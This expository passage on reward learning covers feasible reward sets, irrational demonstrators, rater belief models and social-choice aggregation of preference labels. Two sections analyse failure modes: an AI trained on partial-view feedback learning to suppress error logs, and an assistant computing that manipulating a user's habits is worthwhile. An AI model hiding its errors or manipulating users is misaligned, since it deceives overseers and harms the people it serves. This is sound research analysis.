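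The second result allows every demonstrator to be poor, provided that together they cover enough of the task and their bounds are nearly exact. A demonstrator's shortfall under any reward is the gap between the best behaviour under that reward and the truly optimal behaviour, plus the gap between the truly optimal behaviour and the demonstrator's. Suppose the truly optimal behaviour beats a demonstrator by 0.3 under the true reward, and the declared bound is also 0.3. If a wrong reward preserves this lead but rates some other behaviour 0.1 above the truly optimal one, the demonstrator is 0.4 short, which exceeds the bound, so the learner eliminates that reward. If the wrong reward also reduces the lead to 0.1, the demonstrator is only 0.2 short, and only a different demonstrator can eliminate that reward. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough to eliminate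 every reward that is wrong by more than a chosen margin.

The second result does not require a good demonstrator, but it requires knowing accurately how bad the demonstrators are. If the bound in this example were 0.5 instead of 0.3, neither wrong reward would be ruled out.

Common alternatives fit one reward to all the data. *Maximum entropy* methods assume that demonstrators take better actions exponentially more often, and choose the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Kim and colleagues construct a two-action task in which a good demonstrator almost always takes the right action while many bad ones always take the wrong one. With enough bad demonstrators, maximum entropy scores the wrong action far above the right one. In the feasible-set approach, bad demonstrators with a bound of 1 have no influence, however many there are. If the good demonstrator is right 90%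 of the time and has a bound of 0.1, the wrong action can score at most 0.11 above the right one.

Rankings can fail in a similar way. In another of their examples, a perfect demonstrator and two mediocre ones all outrank a bad one, but nobody ranks the perfect one against the mediocre ones. The mediocre demonstrators mostly take the second-best action. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the three comparisons gives all the reward to that action, because two demonstrators favor it and only one favors the best action.

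### Tests on a grid and a language model

To test the theory, Kim and colleagues simulated travel on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the traveller elsewhere. In one version, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. All the bounds were 0.1. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower numbers are better.

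| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more striking because no demonstrator comes close to optimal and maximum entropy hardly improves with more demonstrators. However, a reward that rates every route equally would score a perfect 0 on this measure. Adding constraints can flatten the remaining rewards, so a falling score doesn't by itself show that the learner can tell good routes from bad ones. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the feasible reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a poor baseline.

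Their language-model experiment avoids the problem, because a reward that scores all solutions equally gets only 50% on its test. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote the placeholder "unknown" in place of the others. The model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum entropy baseline averaged 32.3%, below the 50% for equal scores.

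The choice of baseline probably explains much of this success. Kim and colleagues used a solution in which every tool name was "unknown", the placeholder the demonstrators wrote when they didn't know a tool. Subtracting this baseline from the demonstrations cancels their shared mistake and leaves the correct calls. On a line that needs "add", one demonstrator in five writes "add" and the other four write "unknown". A learner that follows frequency favours "unknown", while one that looks for departures from the baseline favours "add". Real demonstrators don't usually supply a baseline that shows what their errors look like. If the four had written "multiply" instead, this baseline would not have cancelled the mistake.

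### From a yes or no to a degree

Even with bounds, a reward is either in the set or out of it. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) instead measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible result under each reward. In its example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and the other two 0. Requiring the muffin to be optimal would rule out both rewards, but it falls short by only 0.01 under the first and by 1 under the second.

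A learner that must either accept or reject each reward can still accept every reward whose shortfall is below a threshold. For a single demonstrator, this is the same inequality that Kim and colleagues use. However, their bound is a claim about the demonstrator that can be false, while the threshold is only the amount of mismatch the learner will tolerate.

The degree also changes how much data the learner needs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, each offering the same two actions, and the hypothesis class contains only rewards that value each action the same everywhere. If the expert always takes the first action, every reward that favours it survives. If the expert takes the second action in just one situation, the strict set contains only rewards that value both actions equally. To find the strict set, a learner therefore has to observe the expert in all 1,000 situations.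 Lazzati and colleagues prove that this problem remains even when both the rewards and the environment have a simple linear structure. If the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, the single deviation lowers the expert's average reward by only 0.001, so a learner that measures the shortfall can miss the deviation with little error. Lazzati and colleagues also give an algorithm that, under the same linear structure, estimates the shortfall from an amount of data that doesn't grow with the number of situations.

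They allow a demonstrator to have a minimum shortfall as well as a maximum. Declaring that someone is at least 0.1 from optimal rules out indifference, under which nobody falls short. In the three-action example, declaring this about all three demonstrators would leave an empty set, because one of the actions has to be the best.

A degree of compatibility doesn't determine which reward to use. If the soup and the cake swap values in the first candidate, the muffin still falls short by 0.01, but the recommended meal changes from cake to soup.

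### Acting when several rewards remain

Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless only if every remaining reward leads to the same result in use. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) replace this test with a measure of the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee. Suppose two possible rewards remain, one giving three actions the values (1, 0, 0) and the other (0.9, 1, 0). The best action differs between them, but taking the first action loses at most 0.1 under either. Taking it 91% of the time and the second action 9% of the time lowers the worst-case loss to about 0.09. The equal mix that Lazzati and Metelli suggest would raise it to 0.5, because the second action is worth nothing under the first reward.

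According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods act on an arbitrary reward from the set. The table compares this rule with three others for the example in which the demonstrators pick a and b with bounds of 0.2. The last column assumes that the intended reward is in the set.

| Rule | Action | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Use any surviving reward | Possibly c | 0.6 |
| Separate the demonstrators from a random baseline | a or b | 0.2 |
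| Use the average surviving reward, (0.39, 0.39, 0.22) | a or b | 0.2 |
| Minimise the worst-case loss | a 43%, b 43%, c 14% | 0.17 |

An arbitrary reward may rank c highest when the intended reward is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The baseline rule, which Kim and colleagues use, gives c a reward of zero, but the choice between a and b then depends on how the software breaks ties. By the definition of the bounds, copying either demonstrator would also have guaranteed a loss of no more than 0.2. Learning a reward therefore gains little over imitation in this small task. A learned reward is more useful when the environment changes and there is no longer any behaviour to copy.

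The worst-case rule sometimes takes c, although nobody demonstrated it, because c might be the best action. Kim and colleagues offer a way to discourage this by requiring undemonstrated actions to be worse than demonstrated ones by a chosen margin. This inductive bias is sensible if the demonstrators knew all their options, but in the portal task it could discourage taking a shortcut that nobody had discovered.

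Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that averaging the possible rewards with equal weight also has a hidden bias. It favours some behaviours before the learner sees any demonstrations, because those behaviours are optimal under a larger share of the rewards. They adjust the weights to remove this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average reward. They present averaging as a compromise between acting on an arbitrary reward, which often fails in new environments, and guarding against the worst-case reward, which can be too cautious and hard to compute.

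The worst-case approach does have a useful feature: it shows when the feedback is too weak to use. In a simulation from the robustness paper, a person called Alice values three items on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the learner must estimate how much she prefers one way of driving to another. The correct answer is 0.39, but after six pieces of feedback the surviving rewards allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't even tell which way she prefers. It picks the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. If it chose a surviving reward arbitrarily, its answer could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

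These guarantees fail if a false bound has ruled out the intended reward. If three demonstrators each pick a different action and are all wrongly declared optimal, the only reward functions left value all the actions equally. The calculated worst-case loss is therefore zero for every action. But if the intended reward is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a learner that picks c loses 0.5.

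## A demonstrator whose rationality is unknown

Kim and colleagues could learn from poor demonstrators because they had a limit on how poor each one was. An engineer who watches people in ordinary life has no such limit. Suppose someone says they want to diet and then orders cake every evening. They may want to be healthy but lack willpower, which would make the cake a mistake, or they may want the cake and mention dieting only to please their doctor.

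Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching the person for longer cannot decide between such explanations by itself. They treat behaviour as the product of two things that a learner cannot observe. One is the reward function R. The other is the *planner* p, which is the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward into behaviour. Weak willpower, forgetfulness and false beliefs all belong to the planner. If π is the person's *policy*, meaning what they would do in every situation, then

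p(R) = π

A planner and a reward that satisfy this equation are *compatible* with the person's behaviour.

### Why every goal fits

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows the policy perfectly, so that any remaining ambiguity cannot come from a shortage of data. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy, which makes every reward compatible with that policy. Perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore leaves every goal in the version space.

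If an expert always acts optimally, a learner can reduce the ambiguity about the expert's reward by watching the expert in new environments, because a learner with the wrong reward will eventually predict the wrong action. This doesn't work when the person's rationality is unknown, because the learner can attribute any wrong prediction to irrationality.

An AI that cannot identify the goal might look for a policy that is reasonably safe under every candidate goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how little this can achieve. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which its regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

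Pairing each reward with its opposite shows why. Suppose the largest possible regret occurs under a reward where the best behaviour earns 10 and the worst earns 0. An AI that earns 7 has a regret of 3. Under the opposite reward it earns −7 when it could have earned 0, so its regret is 7. The safest choice against these two rewards is to earn 5, which gives a regret of 5 under both.

### Five explanations of one person

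Suppose we observe the dieter in three situations. When asked about their plans, they say they want to diet. At dessert, they choose cake over fruit. At a busy road, they wait instead of stepping out. The table gives five explanations compatible with this behaviour, and the advice an assistant would give if it adopted the reward in each.

| Reward | Planner | Advice at dessert | Advice at the road |
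|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces these habits whatever the reward | No preference | No preference |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Cake | Wait |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Fruit | Step out |
| Being healthy | Sensible, but gives in to temptation | Fruit | Wait |
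| Being unhealthy | The exact reverse of the sensible planner | Cake | Step out |

The top three explanations are *degenerate*, because they copy the person's behaviour into either the planner or the reward and leave the other part trivial. When the reward is zero, the planner contains all the behaviour. When the planner is greedy, meaning that it takes the highest immediate reward, the person wants to do everything they do, including both eating cake and saying that they are dieting. Reversing both the greedy planner and its reward describes someone who always does what they like least.

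Most people would choose the explanation in which the dieter wants to be healthy. The reverse explanation is that the dieter wants to harm themselves but plans so badly that they wait at the road by mistake and succeed only when they eat dessert. This is absurd, but it predicts the person's behaviour just as accurately.

Even a more revealing observation, such as the dieter walking the long way home to avoid a bakery, would not rule out the greedy explanation, which can fit it by adding one point for taking the long way home. The observation also fits a planner described in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), which foresees the temptation and takes a detour around it.

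### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this preference using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A learner that prefers simplicity halves the weight it gives an explanation for each extra bit in that explanation's shortest program.

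Take the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward. A short program can apply the planner to the reward and so produce the policy, which means that the policy cannot be much more complex than the pair. Other short programs turn the policy into the degenerate pairs. For example, one program creates a reward that pays 1 whenever an action matches the policy, and adds a planner that searches for the highest reward. Writing K for complexity, we get

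K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where c is a constant that covers the short conversion programs. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of any behaviour.

A similar argument applies to opposite rewards. Reversing a planner and its reward takes only two minus signs, so wanting to be healthy and wanting to be unhealthy are about equally complex when each is paired with its matching planner. If a learner gave the two rewards exactly equal weight, their average would be zero for every action.

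Both results depend on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation needs a long program. The sensible explanation would then be the simplest, but only because we had built it into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for languages in which the conversions are short. Most ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

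They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Part of their argument is that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains these details, so they don't by themselves make the sensible explanation more complex. But that explanation also has to specify which behaviour counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that between cultures and within them. If specifying this took only 20 extra bits, each degenerate pair would have about a million times as much weight as the sensible one.

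| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward is compatible with any behaviour | Proved |
| Every policy risks at least half the largest possible regret | Proved |
| Degenerate pairs are among the simplest | Proved if the language makes the conversions short |
| A sensible pair and its opposite are about equally complex | Proved on the same condition |
| A sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate pairs | Conjecture with informal arguments |

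Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent at dessert and greedy at the road. The proof doesn't cover every complexity penalty that machine learning engineers use. In a note on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a blog version of the argument, Rohin Shah says the argument suggests that the other penalties would fail too.

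### Learning a person's biases

Engineers usually avoid the problem by assuming that people are rational apart from random errors. Shah and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long tasks take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. A learner that assumes random errors has no basis for favoring this explanation over one in which the student wanted to finish even later.

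Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If a learner assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

A person's bias can make their behaviour more informative about their goals than perfect rationality would, if the learner identifies the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference to a learner only if it knows they are an optimist.

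Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They represented the planner with a neural network and assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone still allows the reversed explanation, because someone who always maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who always minimises its opposite. They therefore tried two further assumptions separately.

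One assumption was that the person is close to optimal. This rules out planners that systematically pursue the opposite of what the person wants, but not the greedy explanation, under which the person is perfectly rational. It even counts against the sensible explanation of the dieter, that they want to be healthy, because this implies a mistake every evening, while wanting cake implies none. We cannot test the assumption by watching behaviour, because any behaviour is optimal under some reward. Kim and colleagues make a numerical version of the same assumption when they declare a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal.

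The other assumption was that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks, such as games with stated scores. The learner trains the planner on those tasks, then uses it to infer the reward from the person's behaviour in other tasks. An engineer can partly check this by testing whether the learned planner predicts how the person plays further games. That test assumes that the person is trying to score points, and it cannot show that they plan the same way outside games. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

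They found that learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, engineers will need to combine learning from data with what we already know about human biases.

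### Fitting a level of rationality

A more modest approach keeps the assumption of noisy choices but measures how noisy they are. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the chance of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β·r(c)), where r(c) is the option's reward and β measures the person's rationality. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. Many earlier methods set β to 1 for every kind of feedback, although answering a comparison may be much easier than giving a demonstration.

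Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by first asking the person to give feedback as if they had a particular reward that the learner already knows. In simulated navigation tasks, using the fitted value led to much better rewards than the default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because each mistake then counts more heavily against the true reward. If a person picks an option worth one point less than the other, the probability of that choice under the true reward is 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5.

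Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who focused on the most intense moments of an experience, though a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better. Fitting β didn't help with optimists. The β fitted to optimists varied more between rewards, so a value measured on one reward was less useful for another. With extreme optimism, no reward made the noisy model match the behaviour well.

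Predicting behaviour accurately doesn't guarantee the right reward either. For very short-sighted people, the noisy model with a fitted β predicted behaviour closely, but it did so about equally well for every reward that Ghosal and colleagues sampled, so checking the predictions alone would not have revealed a wrong reward.

They then tested seven people, who gave both comparisons and demonstrations for five known rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to handle. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The results are encouraging, but the study was small, and people may not pursue an assigned goal the way they pursue their own.

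The method also assumes that β is positive, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones. If we change the sign of both β and the reward, their product stays the same and so do all the predicted choices. We therefore can't determine the correct sign from any amount of data unless we know the reward. A calibration task provides a known reward, as long as the person is trying to do what the engineer asked.

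### Assumptions that people share

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions they didn't get from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They propose finding a small set of these assumptions and building them into the learner.

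In the discussion below Armstrong's post, a commenter argued that the reversed explanations should be easy to reject, because someone who picks up a kitchen knife normally makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward is easy to reject, but said that many wrong rewards would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that adding enough constraints would amount to writing the right reward by hand. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it shows that a learner needs at least one assumption but not how many. The commenter's example relies on the assumption that the person doesn't want to be stabbed.

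Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing as if he holds that pair. If she wants to win money and trusts the odds, she should stay in. She should also stay in if she has the opposite goal, wanting Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and trusts his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Human brain activity has no labels, so someone would have to decide which activity counts as estimating the odds. Brain data could inform that decision, but it would still depend on an assumption about what the activity means.

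The simplest source of further information is what people say about their own mistakes. The dieter could tell the learner, "I want to be healthy, and ordering the cake was a mistake." But this statement is also behaviour, and a planner can explain it like any other behaviour. To use the statement, the learner has to assume that people report their goals more reliably than they act on them. The learner can observe that the dieter approves of fruit and chooses cake, but not which of the two reflects the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people are often blind to their own biases, and that even the order of questions can change what they say about their values.

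A learner also needs an assumption about what happens to a person's goal when an AI changes their behaviour. Suppose an assistant can get the dieter hooked on a cheap snack. Their new behaviour could mean that they now want the snack, or that the assistant has overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small probability that the new goal is genuine can make manipulation look worthwhile. Suppose leaving the dieter alone is worth 0.500, while getting them hooked is worth 0.497 under their original goal and a perfect 1 under the new one. If the assistant gives the new goal a 1% chance of being genuine, manipulation has an expected value of about 0.502, so the assistant prefers it.

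### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rational person can still give misleading feedback if they don't know what happened. A rater who approves of a program with a security flaw may have missed the flaw or may not care about it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of an AI's work. In its model, a rater forms a belief about what happened, calculates the average reward under that belief, and then makes noisy comparisons.

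In one example, an AI installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. Installing the driver is worth 1 point and installing CUDA is worth another 10, while a visible failure loses 5 points and a hidden failure loses 6. If the AI suppresses the error message, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as not trying to install CUDA. If the rater thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, they value the silent log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping after the driver and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure is worth −4, so the rater prefers the silent log. Training on this feedback teaches the AI to hide errors unless the rater is at least 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

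A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, which the rater prefers. But if the rater doubts that silence means success, the AI learns to produce a long, unwanted log to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, any loss of performance from training on appearances in this way means that the AI makes its work look better than it is, gives up real value to avoid being underrated, or both.

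Even an engineer who knows exactly what the rater believes may not be able to correct for it fully. Suppose an AI has three actions, a, b and c. The rater can recognise b but cannot tell a from c, and thinks they are equally likely. The feedback then depends only on how b compares with the average of a and c, so the engineer cannot learn from it whether a or c is better.

| Reward for a, b and c | Average of a and c | Best action |
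|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4 (intended) | 2 | c |
| 2, 3, 2 | 2 | b |
| 10, 3, −6 | 2 | a |

Under all three rewards, the rater prefers b to the ambiguous outcome 73% of the time. Even with unlimited feedback, the learner therefore cannot tell which of the three actions is best, or rule out a, which is the worst under the intended reward. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the learner cannot detect a change to the reward if the change averages to zero under every belief the rater might form.

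Lang and colleagues tested a learner that was given the rater's beliefs in four simulated versions of the installation tasks. It learned the best behaviour in three of them, while standard training failed in all four. In the remaining version it still hid errors, because a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the AI has suppressed error messages. The theory predicted similar ambiguity in one of the successful versions, and they attribute the learner's success there to luck.

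*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows when knowing the rater's beliefs does remove the ambiguity. It assumes a rater scores an outcome by adding up the features they believe it has, such as simplicity or a security flaw, each weighted by how much the rater likes that feature. The learner knows which features the rater believes are present, but not how much the rater likes them. It can recover the correct scores if the rater's beliefs about the examples vary enough that adding and subtracting them can reproduce the true features of every possible outcome.

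Suppose a rater scores four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The scores then contain no information about how the rater feels about flaws, so a reward that favours insecure code fits the feedback perfectly. If the engineer adds a fifth piece with a flaw that the rater does notice, the learner can work out how much the rater dislikes flaws and apply this to the flaw the rater missed.

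This solution moves the normative assumption into the model of the rater's beliefs. An engineer can check such a model more directly than a claim about someone's willpower, for example by asking the rater whether they noticed the flaw, though the rater has to answer honestly. Lang and colleagues prove that when all the observations matter and the ambiguity is already gone, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred scores.

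Lang and Forré also show that the learner can use a broader model instead of the exact one if the broader model can represent every combination of true scores and feedback that the exact model allows, and if the feedback still leaves no ambiguity within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but haven't tested this. A broader model is more likely to include the rater's real beliefs, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one, so the engineer may need more varied examples to identify the goal.

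## Two groups of raters pooled into one reward

A rater's beliefs can affect a label without appearing in the data, and so can the rater's identity. Companies usually pool labels from many people and leave out the names. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. An engineer sends each of the three pairs to a different rater, chosen at random. Both groups prefer B to C, so if someone in the larger group compares A with B and someone in the smaller group compares A with C, the labels will be A over B, B over C, and C over A. These are the three labels of the original circle, and they occur together 24% of the time even though no rater has circular preferences.

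In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the learner's input, such as the rater's identity, the date, a passing lapse of judgment, or the instructions the rater was following. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out. Income is not part of the reward model's input, so the model has to give each answer one score for both high- and low-income customers.

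### How a reward model combines the groups

With many labels per pair, the pooled data show A beating B 60% of the time, A beating C 60% of the time, and B always beating C. A has a majority against both B and C, but a reward model trained on these labels scores B highest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another answer. The proof assumes that the engineer picks pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited labels, and lets training give each answer any score. With three answers, adding each answer's two chances gives the same order as averaging them.

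| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y preferred to z)

where both sums run over the other answers z, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The left side is the total of wins that the scores predict for y, and the right side is its total in the data. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted total, so the answer with more wins must end up with the higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo already had this equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

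Only the totals have to match, so the predictions for individual pairs can be badly wrong. In the example, the best fit puts B 0.31 points above A, and A 1.24 points above C. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the actual figure is 40%. This overestimate is offset by an underestimate of how often B beats C, which is 82% in the fit and 100% in the data.

If the engineer drops C from the comparisons, A comes first instead of B. No rater likes C best, but including it changes the winner because every rater prefers B to C, and each of those labels adds to B's total. C might be only a clumsier rewording of B. Language models produce many such near-copies, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the rewards can then depend on how many happen to be in the sample. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that splits weight among near-copies. But B still comes first here if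 A gets half the weight and B and C get a quarter each. The correction's guarantee requires preferences to change gradually as the wording changes, and here every rater prefers B to its near-copy.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If just over a third of the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B would win fewer comparisons and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this incentive to misreport under Borda count.

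Many companies replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before they train, which can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues, that training follows majority preferences if a single rater labels each comparison, though a single label doesn't show whether that rater belonged to the majority.

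Whether B is the wrong winner depends on how strongly people feel. B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. But Borda count can also disadvantage people who have much more to gain or lose than others. Suppose 80% of the students in the admissions example have high incomes, and mentioning the grants makes the answer 1 point worse for each of them and 20 points better for each low-income student. Mentioning the grants is worth 3.2 points on average, yet 80% of the labels favor leaving them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone. Standard training does recover it if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, but that condition doesn't hold here, because the groups differ over only one of the answers.

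### One split, several explanations

In the next example, raters compare only A and B, and 60% of the labels favor A. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous labels like these reveal the overall split but not its cause. The table gives three populations that produce the same data.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees |
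|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A and 80% have no preference, so they guess | 48% | 40% |

A Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 0.4 points in all three cases. That is a fair description of everyone in the first population but of nobody in the second, where the model may even favour the answer that is worse on average. For example, if the larger group prefers A by 1 point and the smaller group prefers B by 10, B is 3.4 points better on average.

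An engineer would want to average out the noise in the first population, serve the two camps in the second separately, and ask for more detail in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on anonymous labels can reliably tell these populations apart. Asking the same rater twice shows how much of the disagreement lasts, and letting raters say "no preference" shows how many were guessing. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar limit for most practical learning methods and shows that the two labels from one person can be about different questions, so the extra data can be as simple as a code number that links each rater's labels.

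### When no reward fits the majority

With two groups of unequal size, majority preferences always match the larger group's ranking, so they cannot form a cycle. A cycle is possible with three groups. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such voting paradoxes in the 18th century.

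In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no ties, some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. No ranking can match a cycle of majorities, just as none could match the original circle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a single ranking, and any scores in that order agree with every majority. This test is looser than the one Pukdee and colleagues use, which requires the scores to reproduce the exact percentages.

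Training may not find a reward that agrees with every majority, even when one exists. The majority preferences of the 60–40 raters form no cycle, and a reward that ranks A, B, C agrees with all of them, but Bradley–Terry training returns B, A, C. Liu and colleagues use the same example, with five raters and different labels, to show that standard training can fail to rank first an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others.

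They also study how common cycles are. With three answers, about 6% of the ways to divide raters among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. With n answers and at least three raters, they prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The simplest version assumes that each rater picks a ranking completely at random. Three such raters then form a cycle on any given set of three answers with probability 1/18. Thirty answers contain ten separate sets of three, which gives at least a 44% chance of a cycle somewhere. With 300 answers, the chance is at least 99.7%.

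The more general version assumes a *Luce model*, in which every answer has a positive weight. A rater draws a top answer with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the next from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The weights must lie between fixed limits, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

The bound assumes that all the raters draw from the same weights. The chance that a rater puts one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of both weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a single reward would describe the whole population perfectly. The cycles come from the votes of a small panel that has to rank many answers, and they would appear even if no group had values of its own. The bound is therefore weak evidence about how often real groups with different values produce cycles. Liu and colleagues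 also acknowledge that raters in practice usually rank only a few answers.

### Why training doesn't report a conflict

When no scores fit the labels, standard training still returns a reward, which is the compromise that Pukdee and colleagues describe. Training minimises a *loss*, which measures how improbable the scores make the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that with a small penalty on large scores, the loss has exactly one lowest point whatever the labels are, so contradictions only change where that point is.

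An engineer can't detect the conflict from the size of the loss either. For the 60–40 raters, the average loss at the best fit is 0.560 (without a penalty, and using natural logarithms). A learner that could choose a separate probability for each pair would reach 0.449. But if the raters had followed the Bradley–Terry model with the fitted scores, the lowest loss would also be exactly 0.560, because the labels affect the loss only through each answer's total wins, and those totals are the same in both cases. To detect the conflict, an engineer would have to compare predictions with results pair by pair, which requires many labels on the same pair. Most preference datasets have too few labels per pair to do this.

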